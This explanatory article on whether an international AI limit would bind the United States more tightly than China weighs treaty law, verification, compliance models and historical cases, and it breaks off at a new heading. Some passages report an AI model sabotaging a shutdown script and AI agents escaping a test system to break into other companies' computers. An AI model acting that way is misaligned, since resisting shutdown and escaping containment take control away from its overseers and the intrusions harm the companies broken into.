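# Would an international AI agreement bind democracies more tightly than China?

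## What limits on AI are being discussed, and what would it mean to comply?

An AI limit is a binding international restriction on developing or using advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China, whose companies build the world's most capable models, have no agreement on such limits as of December 2026. They have agreed to hold talks about AI risks and to alert each other to serious incidents, and the United States says there is an understanding that humans will stay involved in military decisions. None of this requires either country to slow AI development or keep any model off the market.

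Critics of an international AI agreement expect that the United States would comply with it and China would not. No AI treaty has a record that could settle the question, so people on every side reason from the two countries' institutions and from analogies, mostly to older agreements on weapons and trade. How well an analogy applies depends a good deal on what the AI agreement would restrict, and proposals differ widely on that.

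### What a limit could restrict

A cap on training runs is probably the easiest limit to write down. A training run is the process by which a developer turns data into a model, and a large one occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers can state its size as a number of arithmetic operations, so governments could forbid runs above some number or require a licence for them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold at 10^25 operations, although a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties and does not have to stop. A cap is attractive because it applies to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, which are bulky and expensive. But developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of operations, so a cap that excluded dangerous models in one year might admit them two years later, and the parties would have to keep negotiating a lower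 one.

Much of the discussion in 2026 has concerned a different target, automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code and design and run the experiments used to develop the next AI systems. The worry is that each generation will speed up work on the next until developers can no longer check what they are building. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has suggested that analysts identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster under this proposal than it does now. IFP leaves open whether the thresholds should be based on the speed of the research or the kind of capability under development. Its proposal also relies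 on incentives, whereas an international limit would have to prohibit something before anyone could violate it.

Governments could instead allow development but restrict release. In April Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, disclosed that an unreleased model named Mythos had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A release rule would require a developer to keep such a model from the public, or from all but vetted users, until it passed agreed tests. A public release is hard to hide, so a breach would be easier to detect than a secret training run.

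These rules would burden the United States and China unevenly. Most leading American models are closed, with their design kept secret, while China is seeking worldwide adoption of cheaper open-source models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anyone can copy an open model once it is released, and no government can recall it. A rule on releasing models would therefore constrain the Chinese approach most, while a compute cap would weigh more on the American approach, which relies on the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres.

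A limit could also cover how AI is used, especially by armed forces. For example, it could ban letting AI start an attack without a human decision.

Governments would sign any of these agreements, but companies would have to do much of the work of complying, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. Each government would have to impose the limit on its companies through its own laws or orders. It would also have to regulate itself, by applying the limit to its ministries, state laboratories, intelligence services and armed forces. So an agreement can fail because a company deceives its government, or because a government cheats, perhaps with a company's help.

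It can be difficult to tell from abroad whether a government knew about or ordered what its companies did. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). No agreement between the two countries forbade distillation. Under an AI limit, though, whether a state had broken its word would depend on the same disputed questions of who knew and who gave the orders.

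### Signing, complying, verifying, enforcing

Suppose the two governments agreed on a cap on training runs. By signing, each would promise to observe the cap, and the promise would become legally binding once that government had completed any approval its own law requires. Complying means keeping companies and state agencies under the cap for as long as the agreement is in force. Verifying means gathering evidence about the other side's conduct and judging whether it is keeping the agreement. Enforcing means penalizing a breach, for instance through trade penalties.

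Compliance, verification and enforcement are separate matters. A country can comply without being able to prove it to a suspicious rival, and inspectors can establish a breach that nobody then punishes. The critics' complaint is about compliance, but many of the replies concern verification and enforcement, so the two camps are sometimes addressing different questions. Someone who thinks China would cheat if it could may still favour an agreement if they expect cheating to be detected and the consequences to outweigh the gains.

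In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe similar steps for a slowdown that begins inside the American industry. Companies would have to agree on a standard and on how to evaluate compliance. The government would then have to write the standard into law, so that no company defects, and eventually extend it abroad. The standard itself is unsettled, and might be based on what models can do, how computing power is allocated, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. States would face the same difficulty, because nobody can tell whether a laboratory is complying until the parties agree on what the limit measures.

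Breach also differs from withdrawal. A state breaches an agreement by violating it while it is still in force. It can instead end its obligations lawfully by withdrawing as the agreement allows, usually after a period of notice. Both happened under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited one, and admitted the violation in 1989. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001, as the treaty permitted, and left in June 2002.

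Withdrawing from an agreement and secretly breaching it can both wreck it, but withdrawing with notice gives the other side time to react. For example, a new American president could withdraw from an AI limit on the agreed terms, while China could breach it by running forbidden work in a hidden data centre. A government that stops attending an informal dialogue has done neither, and most of what Washington and Beijing have arranged on AI so far is informal.

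### How the question became practical in 2026

According to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. It warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test system, reached the internet and broken into the computers of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

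A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed within about a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and close to 1,400 had signed by mid-September. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that a company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so pacing has to be collective, and each participant needs a way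 to check on the others.

The letter is a request from individuals and commits nobody to anything. IFP found the request general enough to cover many different policies. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company wrote that development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, but gave no date or threshold. It hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do that.

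Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI now helps to build AI. He added that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. Even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would, he thinks, allow researchers to reduce the danger greatly. He proposed three steps:

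1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and its fellow democracies try to bring authoritarian states into the effort, "to the extent this is possible", without playing down how hard it is to check that a government complies.

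Anthropic has publicly committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, but a company's promise doesn't bind any state. The other two steps are proposals. An AI limit with China would be part of the third, which Amodei describes as an attempt.

Neither government took up the idea. ABC News reported that Trump had already been warning that efforts to regulate AI would help China, and China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had also called for the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is unlikely to have made Beijing more receptive. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

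Diplomats had meanwhile been working on a more modest step, an official AI dialogue between the United States and China. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed it in Beijing in May. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese side described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

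Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities. But the precedents are poor. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two governments announced that they would set up the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not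 define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Under the published terms, a government that kept quiet about an accident could plausibly claim it had broken no promise. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

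On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The account of it comes from Bessent, who gave CNBC two versions the next day. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These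 would restrict different things. A drone that picks its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would violate the first version but satisfy the second. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. The understanding covers the use of AI in war and doesn't restrict training or research.

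The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

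## What exactly is the argument that China would be bound less tightly?

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to nothing on AI that either would find hard to keep. A binding limit would be hard to keep, and critics expect the burden to fall only on the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether America would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, and he said he did not know, because China might carry on.

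Hardly anyone proposes that America should pause alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who keep attacking a one-sided pause after hearing that supporters want a mutual and enforceable one. But the supporter in the dialogue grants that China might sign and then cheat in secret, and that this is a serious objection. Any two rivals have reason to worry about secret cheating, but the critics more specifically expect asymmetric compliance, in which both parties accept the same obligation but only one faces strong pressure to keep it.

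### Where the critics agree and differ

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026) that China would be bound less tightly because it lacks the rule of law. Without the rule of law, in their view, politics comes before any written restriction, especially when the other party is a rival. They say the rule of law generally backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so Americans would "more or less" obey an AI limit, while Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China did. They make the same complaint about trade agreements, saying that China takes access to foreign markets but uses state power to stop other countries enforcing the terms in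 China.

They make a stronger claim about the Cold War, that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while agreements were in effect. The argument requires only that cheating would be much harder for an American government than for a Chinese one.

Dodge and Hochberg also think that inspectors could do little to correct the imbalance. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign or part of a protein design, and an inspector would find the same equipment each time. This is a good objection to limits on how countries use AI, but it is less persuasive against a cap on training runs, which depends on the amount of computing and not on the model's purpose. They reply that no inspection or ceiling can capture computing time, engineering talent or electricity. They would rather have the United States deny China the inputs to advanced AI, although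 they admit that the present controls on chips leak badly. They also claim that China seeks talks to slow America down, but that is a separate argument about motive, since a government can sign an agreement for selfish reasons and still keep it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is just as wary of a treaty but says little about Chinese institutions. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, welcomed talks but advised against signing anything binding. It described two ways a country can suffer for honouring an agreement. The other side may leave openly after the loyal parties have spent years planning around the limits, or it may stay in and build in secret. R Street blames both on how hard it is to verify compliance and how easy it is to defect. Negotiators could measure warships by the ton, it argues, but they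 have no comparable unit for AI, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks the same as one that follows them. It therefore favours regular contact, voluntary norms and crisis channels, none of which would constrain American developers.

R Street's warning that a country could openly leave an agreement applies to democracies too, since an American president could withdraw as easily as a Chinese leader. Only its warning about secret work supports the claim that China would be the less reliable party. Even that warning is about whichever party defects, and R Street doesn't argue that a closed political system makes defection more likely.

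Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later on AI and China in the Biden White House. Shortly before the May summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China was unlikely to abide by it. He agrees with Dodge and Hochberg on this, but he mainly blames China's position in the AI race. He argues that the Chinese government fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears what a terrorist might do with a dangerous model, so it will resist any rule that keeps it from catching up.

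In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire said the Biden administration considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea, partly because officials believed they could secure a lasting American lead. They also did not expect China to cooperate in good faith, which here means keeping an agreement even when breaking it would benefit China and go unnoticed. McGuire was even more worried about a future in which China had moved ahead. He said he would not be confident then that China would keep its side of a bargain, and he didn't think any state in America's position would be confident either.

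By September, McGuire was writing that the two countries will eventually need an agreement to keep either from fielding a model that endangers the public. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he called one "exceedingly unlikely under current strategic conditions." He estimated that American laboratories were six months to a year ahead, and China still believed it could overtake them. If the gap grew so wide that China gave up that hope, he thinks, it would have reason to accept limits in exchange for limits on American AI. It would also be far more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States, with its better models, to detect a breach and retaliate.

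Dodge, Hochberg and McGuire all oppose signing a treaty now, but they disagree about what would have to change first. Dodge and Hochberg's argument implies that an agreement would have to wait for a different kind of government in Beijing. In McGuire's view, the United States could make one enforceable by extending its lead, which he would do by tightening export controls.

Under McGuire's plan, a lead wide enough to make China comply might prevent the agreement from being signed. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. McGuire answers that a China with little bargaining power would settle for even modest constraints on American AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out another problem: if a large lead in AI gives its owner a durable and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive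 to take part in monitoring that would weaken that advantage. This is harder for McGuire to answer because he describes American leadership in AI as strategically existential.

### The premises

Taken together, the critics' case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States is an open state, where the press, courts and employees can expose and contest what the government does, so people inside the country would hold it to its promise.
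2. China is a closed state, where they largely cannot, so nobody inside would do the same.
3. Other countries would not discover Chinese breaches either.
4. A hidden breach would bring China a decisive gain.
5. So the United States is better off with no agreement than with an unequal one.

By themselves, the claims about each country's domestic institutions show that the pressure to comply would be uneven, but not that anyone would cheat, because a government that nobody can hold to account may still not want to break a particular promise. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over the claims about the United States. One wrote, "The US system is transparent and open. The Chinese system is closed." Another worried more that an American intelligence or military agency would secretly ignore a pause, whatever the public wanted. If that worry is justified, the two countries are more alike than the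 critics suppose, but that would not help supporters of an agreement much, because a limit that both sides secretly break is no better than one that only China breaks.

Whether other countries would discover a breach depends partly on the nature of the Chinese state, since a foreign government learns less about a country where journalists and employees cannot speak. But even a government that silences everyone who works at a data centre may be unable to hide the building or its power supply. Discovery also has to lead to a response. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at the discovery of a violation and lists among its limitations that it does not specify what response would deter one. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar point about German rearmament between the wars, which the other powers knew about and did not punish.

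The critics' claim that cheating could bring a decisive gain has the least agreement behind it. It is most plausible for automated AI research, where a slight lead could keep widening. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the podcast, called that story too simple. A law firm adopting a powerful new model still has to persuade its clients, check that the system is secure and settle the contracts, and he expects such delays across the economy to reduce the value of a lead of a few months. McGuire replied that his case had never depended on a sudden explosion of capability, and that a larger lead is worth having regardless. But if the value of a lead grows only gradually with its size, the gain from cheating also grows gradually and need not be decisive. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also doubts that a few months matter so much, arguing that America's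 real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China.

### A simple model

A short inequality shows how these claims fit together. Suppose a government weighs what it would gain from a breach against what the breach would probably cost. It complies when

G < p × R + D

where G is the gain from the breach, p is the chance that the other side detects it and responds, R is the cost of that response, and D is the cost at home, for example in resignations, prosecutions or a lost election. The domestic cost stands outside the multiplication because a government may have to pay it even if no foreign rival ever reacts.

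In this example, which uses invented numbers, an open state and a closed state would each gain 10 from a breach and lose 20 if the other side responded. Because of leaks and press reports, the chance of detection and response is 0.9 for the open state, which would also lose 5 at home from any breach. The chance is only 0.3 for the closed state, which would lose nothing at home.

| Case | G | p | R | D | p × R + D | Result |
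|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 23 | Complies |
| Closed state | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 6 | Cheats |
| Closed state, better detection | 10 | 0.55 | 20 | 0 | 11 | Complies |
| Closed state, costlier response | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 0 | 12 | Complies |
| Closed state, smaller gain | 5 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 6 | Complies |

The open state expects to lose 23 from a breach, more than twice what it would gain, so it complies. The closed state expects to lose 6 and gain 10, so it cheats. This is a simplified version of the critics' argument, which does not require Chinese leaders to be more dishonest than American ones.

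Each of the last three rows changes a single number for the closed state and reverses the result. Intelligence collection might raise the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.55. Leverage, the ability to penalize the other side or withhold something it needs, might raise the penalty for a breach from 20 to 40. Or negotiators might design the agreement so that cheating gains only 5. None of these changes makes China more open. The result would also reverse if something inside the Chinese system imposed a penalty of more than 4 on its leaders for a breach.

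In this example, the open state would comply even if it faced no penalty at home for a breach, since 0.9 × 20 is already 18. Most of the difference between the two countries comes from detection. American openness matters here mainly because Chinese officials can read American newspapers and court filings, and much less because a court might order the government to stop. With other numbers, the courts could matter more.

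The relevant p is also the estimate made by the government considering a breach. Excellent surveillance that China doesn't know about would catch a breach but not deter it.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same choice in more detail in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the main example, each country's outcome is worth 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances alone gets 3.2 if it gets away with it, but 1.0 if the other side catches it in time, because both then race. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over pausing, and being caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than getting away with it. Dividing 0.7 by 2.2 gives the chance of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable, about 32%. The model has no term for the domestic consequences of cheating, so courts and journalists don't affect the result.

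The result is encouraging for supporters of an agreement, but it holds for a government that calculates correctly and cares about the average outcome. Gan notes that a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. A country that could not survive a single successful breach would want that chance to be much lower. Gan's payoffs are also illustrative, and he says no evidence guides the values he places on survival and strategic control.

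In his simulation, a breach is decisive only if the cheating country can do something important with its lead while the lead lasts. A trailing country that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause catches up with the paused leader after 12 months. But if the leader restarts after the full three years, its research is so much faster that it still reaches the simulation's most advanced level first, in month 39.6.

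### Mistakes, shared danger and the alternative

The inequality assumes that only a country that breaks the agreement suffers a response. But the evidence may be ambiguous, and a government can respond to a breach that never happened. Daley cites the American and Soviet talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. He expects AI monitoring to leave similar doubts, which domestic opponents of an agreement could use to demand ever more assurance.

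Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence, because a country that expects punishment either way has less reason to behave. If f is the chance that a country which complies will face a response anyway, it complies only when

G < (p − f) × R + D

With the invented numbers above, a 5% false-alarm rate eliminates the advantage of complying over cheating in each of the three cases where the closed state had switched to complying. At any higher rate, it cheats again. The exact figure means little because the margins were already thin, but false alarms weaken the incentive to comply in general. Harsher penalties don't solve this, since they also fall on the innocent. A closed state has particular trouble showing that it has done nothing wrong, because it has few independent journalists or courts whose word a foreign government would accept.

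The model also treats a successful breach as a pure gain. If advanced AI may escape its developers' control, the country that cheats is exposed to the danger it creates, and G shrinks for both sides. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a rough calculation of this effect. Suppose each side values winning the race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and cheating first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. If both sides see a 10% or greater risk of catastrophe, that could be enough to keep them in the agreement.

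*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes this further and treats the race to AI far beyond human ability as a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer a verified agreement to cheating, and races only because it cannot be sure what the other is doing. Neither would then gain from a breach, so verification would only have to reassure each country that the other was complying. This argument depends on what the leaders believe, however. McGuire thinks both governments regard reducing the risks of AI as crucial but secondary to leading in the technology. A Chinese leader who shared the fears of American AI researchers would face a different choice from one who thought them exaggerated, even if the actual danger were the same.

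The inequality can predict whether China would cheat, but it doesn't settle whether the United States should sign. That depends on how the agreement compares with having none, which carries its own risks. Gan's example allows this comparison. He assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country that pauses while its rival advances unchecked gets a payoff of 0.6, compared with 1.0 if both race, so the critics' conclusion holds for an agreement that China is certain to break. But a mutual pause is worth 2.5. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, signing is therefore better than racing if the chance of Chinese compliance is above roughly 21%. Including each country's cost for the monitoring that Gan's model requires raises the figure to about 64%, though the monitoring is also what gives China a reason to comply.

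Dodge and Hochberg would reject the comparison with a race between equals, because they expect the United States to stay ahead by denying China technology and moving as fast as possible. But they do not think the technology is safe. They describe a 2025 experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and they warn that AI systems are starting to act to protect themselves. If so, the comparison should also include the risks of moving as fast as they recommend.

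## How tightly would courts, the press and whistleblowers hold the United States?

The critics start by claiming that Americans would hold their own government to an AI limit. Americans could punish a breach themselves, through a court order, a prosecution or an election, or they could make it public and leave the punishment to China. Dodge and Hochberg rely most on the rule of law, but American courts have enforced treaties less than their argument suggests. Exposure by employees and journalists probably matters more.

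### Treaties in American courts

The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, alongside federal statutes, but judges can apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing. A non-self-executing treaty still binds the United States toward other countries, though judges cannot enforce it until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

This distinction decided *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The authorities had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, which a treaty required them to do. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, ruled that he and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state.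 The justices agreed that the ruling created an obligation under international law. But the Court held that the United States had promised only that Congress and the president would act later, and Congress had passed nothing. The president could not make the ruling binding on state courts by himself, because making law is Congress's job. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

The case counts against the claim that American law backs treaties, since the president wanted to comply with the treaty and the courts would not let him force Texas to do so. The treaty still had some value. The American Society of International Law distinguishes its judicial effect, which the Court denied, from its political effect, and the justices left the president free to comply by other constitutional means. A president could therefore probably order federal agencies to observe an AI limit without a new statute.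 Ordering OpenAI or Google to observe it would be harder unless an existing law gave the president that power.

An AI limit would almost certainly need legislation, partly because American lawyers generally hold that a treaty cannot create crimes or spend public money by itself. Congress can also override a treaty later, because American courts apply a newer statute over an older treaty. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese labourers who had left the United States from returning, although treaties with China had promised that they could come and go. The Supreme Court acknowledged the next year that the law contravened those treaties, but upheld it.

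### How Congress carried out the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and lets international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. It is a useful model for an AI limit because private companies own most of the plants. Congress wrote it into American law through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

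The act is strict with companies. Section 201 makes it a crime for any person, including a company, to knowingly develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon. A judge can impose a prison sentence of any length, and if somebody dies, the penalty is death or life imprisonment. Anyone who obstructs an authorized inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison.

Congress was more guarded about letting foreign inspectors in. Section 305 lets a plant owner refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. To get one for a challenge inspection, which another country demands because it suspects cheating, the government must show probable cause, as it would for a criminal search. Section 304 forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States. Section 307 lets the president refuse an inspection of any American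 facility after determining that the inspection may threaten national security.

*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that inspectors bring their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but that outside analysis could be crucial for establishing whether a country had cheated. Supporters of the convention also objected to the president's power to veto challenge inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they believed that blocking an inspection would violate a basic premise of the convention, and they feared that other countries would copy the provision. That fear has hardly been tested, because no country had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. By then the United States had destroyed its declared stockpile, finishing 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

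A similar law for AI would expose an American company to prosecution for a secret training run but let the president turn inspectors away from a government data centre. China would presumably demand the same right to refuse inspections. If both countries had it, China would probably benefit more, because outsiders have fewer other ways to learn what happens inside a Chinese facility.

A statute also needs a government willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the app kept running through the year while the two sides negotiated a sale. An administration that had ordered a breach of an AI limit would be even less likely to prosecute the companies that helped.

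### Who could sue

Private citizens who sued in federal court to enforce the limit would first have to show standing, meaning that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a court can remedy. A secret breach makes this difficult, because the danger falls on everyone and nobody can prove the conduct. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided in February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave reporters a large collection of documents about the agency's surveillance, the kind of information that the plaintiffs had needed and could have obtained only through a leak.

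Plaintiffs who established standing would face the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court formally recognized the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians who died in a military plane crash. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

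State courts are sometimes easier to bring a case in. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued in San Francisco on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute about business practices and draws heavily on warnings by the companies' executives. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups also want the court to forbid AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, which is close to the limit on automated research that governments might negotiate.

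The groups say the danger has forced them to divert resources from other planned work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organization cannot sue in federal court merely because it spent money opposing the defendant. A California court may therefore hear the groups' case even though a federal court would not. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

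A failed lawsuit can still reveal a good deal if it gets far enough for a judge to order companies to hand over internal records. Forcing such disclosure may be the most useful thing litigation could do under an AI limit. Someone who suspected a secret training run would not need to sue over the treaty if they could find a state or federal law that the company might have broken.

Litigation can also hinder a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a federal suit from September in which four paying subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress. Companies would have a much better defence if a statute had required them to slow down. Without a statute, an American company that tried to honour the spirit of an agreement might be sued for it.

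### What insiders, reporters and Congress have uncovered

Two episodes involving biological weapons give some idea of how long an American government can hide forbidden or doubtful work.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Central Intelligence Agency kept some toxins anyway. A Senate committee led by Frank Church, which was investigating the intelligence agencies, made this public in September 1975, in hearings recorded in *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (Church Committee, 1976). In *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (1975), Colby told the senators that the agency had found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault. A middle-ranking official had decided to keep the toxin because it was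 so costly and difficult to make. He and the officer running the project both said that nobody had told even their immediate superior.

The secret lasted a little over five years. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the agency's work with the army's germ laboratory. A 1973 internal search for questionable activities apparently missed it. The secret came out because Colby kept telling employees to report anything doubtful, and in April 1975 an officer from outside the project reported it.

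Church told the hearing that the CIA had also defied an international commitment for five years. This overstates the case. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in March 1975 and gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks. The CIA therefore violated the treaty for a few months at most, although it disobeyed a president for five years. The episode is better evidence about whether a president can control an agency than about whether the United States keeps treaties. That matters for an AI limit because an agency might continue forbidden work after the White House had ordered it to stop.

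The other case is closer to a treaty dispute. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reported in The New York Times that the government had secretly imitated the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger) reported that American officials had developed a production facility and a model biological bomb, and planned to make a new strain of anthrax. The earliest project dated from 1997, so the secret had lasted about four years. The White House confirmed the research the same day and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). The convention permits defensive work, but whether a model bomb counts as defence is still open to argument.

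Reporters exposed the programme. Infection Control Today's *US Government Admits to Defensive Germ Research* (2001) reported that the relevant congressional oversight committees already knew about it, but they had not disclosed it. Such committees can object to a secret programme, cut its budget or demand changes, but their members generally cannot tell the public about it, so China would be unlikely to learn of a violation from them.

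When a newspaper exposed the projects in 2001, the United States again faced hardly any punishment. Brugger found little reaction abroad, even though the United States had rejected a new protocol for strengthening the convention a few weeks earlier. Officials said a significant reason for rejecting it was the need to keep such projects secret. The terrorist attacks of 11 September came a week after the newspaper report and may have drawn attention away from it.

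Critics can fairly answer that both secrets did come out, and that a Chinese official would have had less reason to expect exposure. But both stayed hidden for four or five years, which is a long time in AI and longer than the whole three-year pause in Gan's simulation. Nobody can tell from these known cases how many others stayed hidden.

### What an employee could safely report

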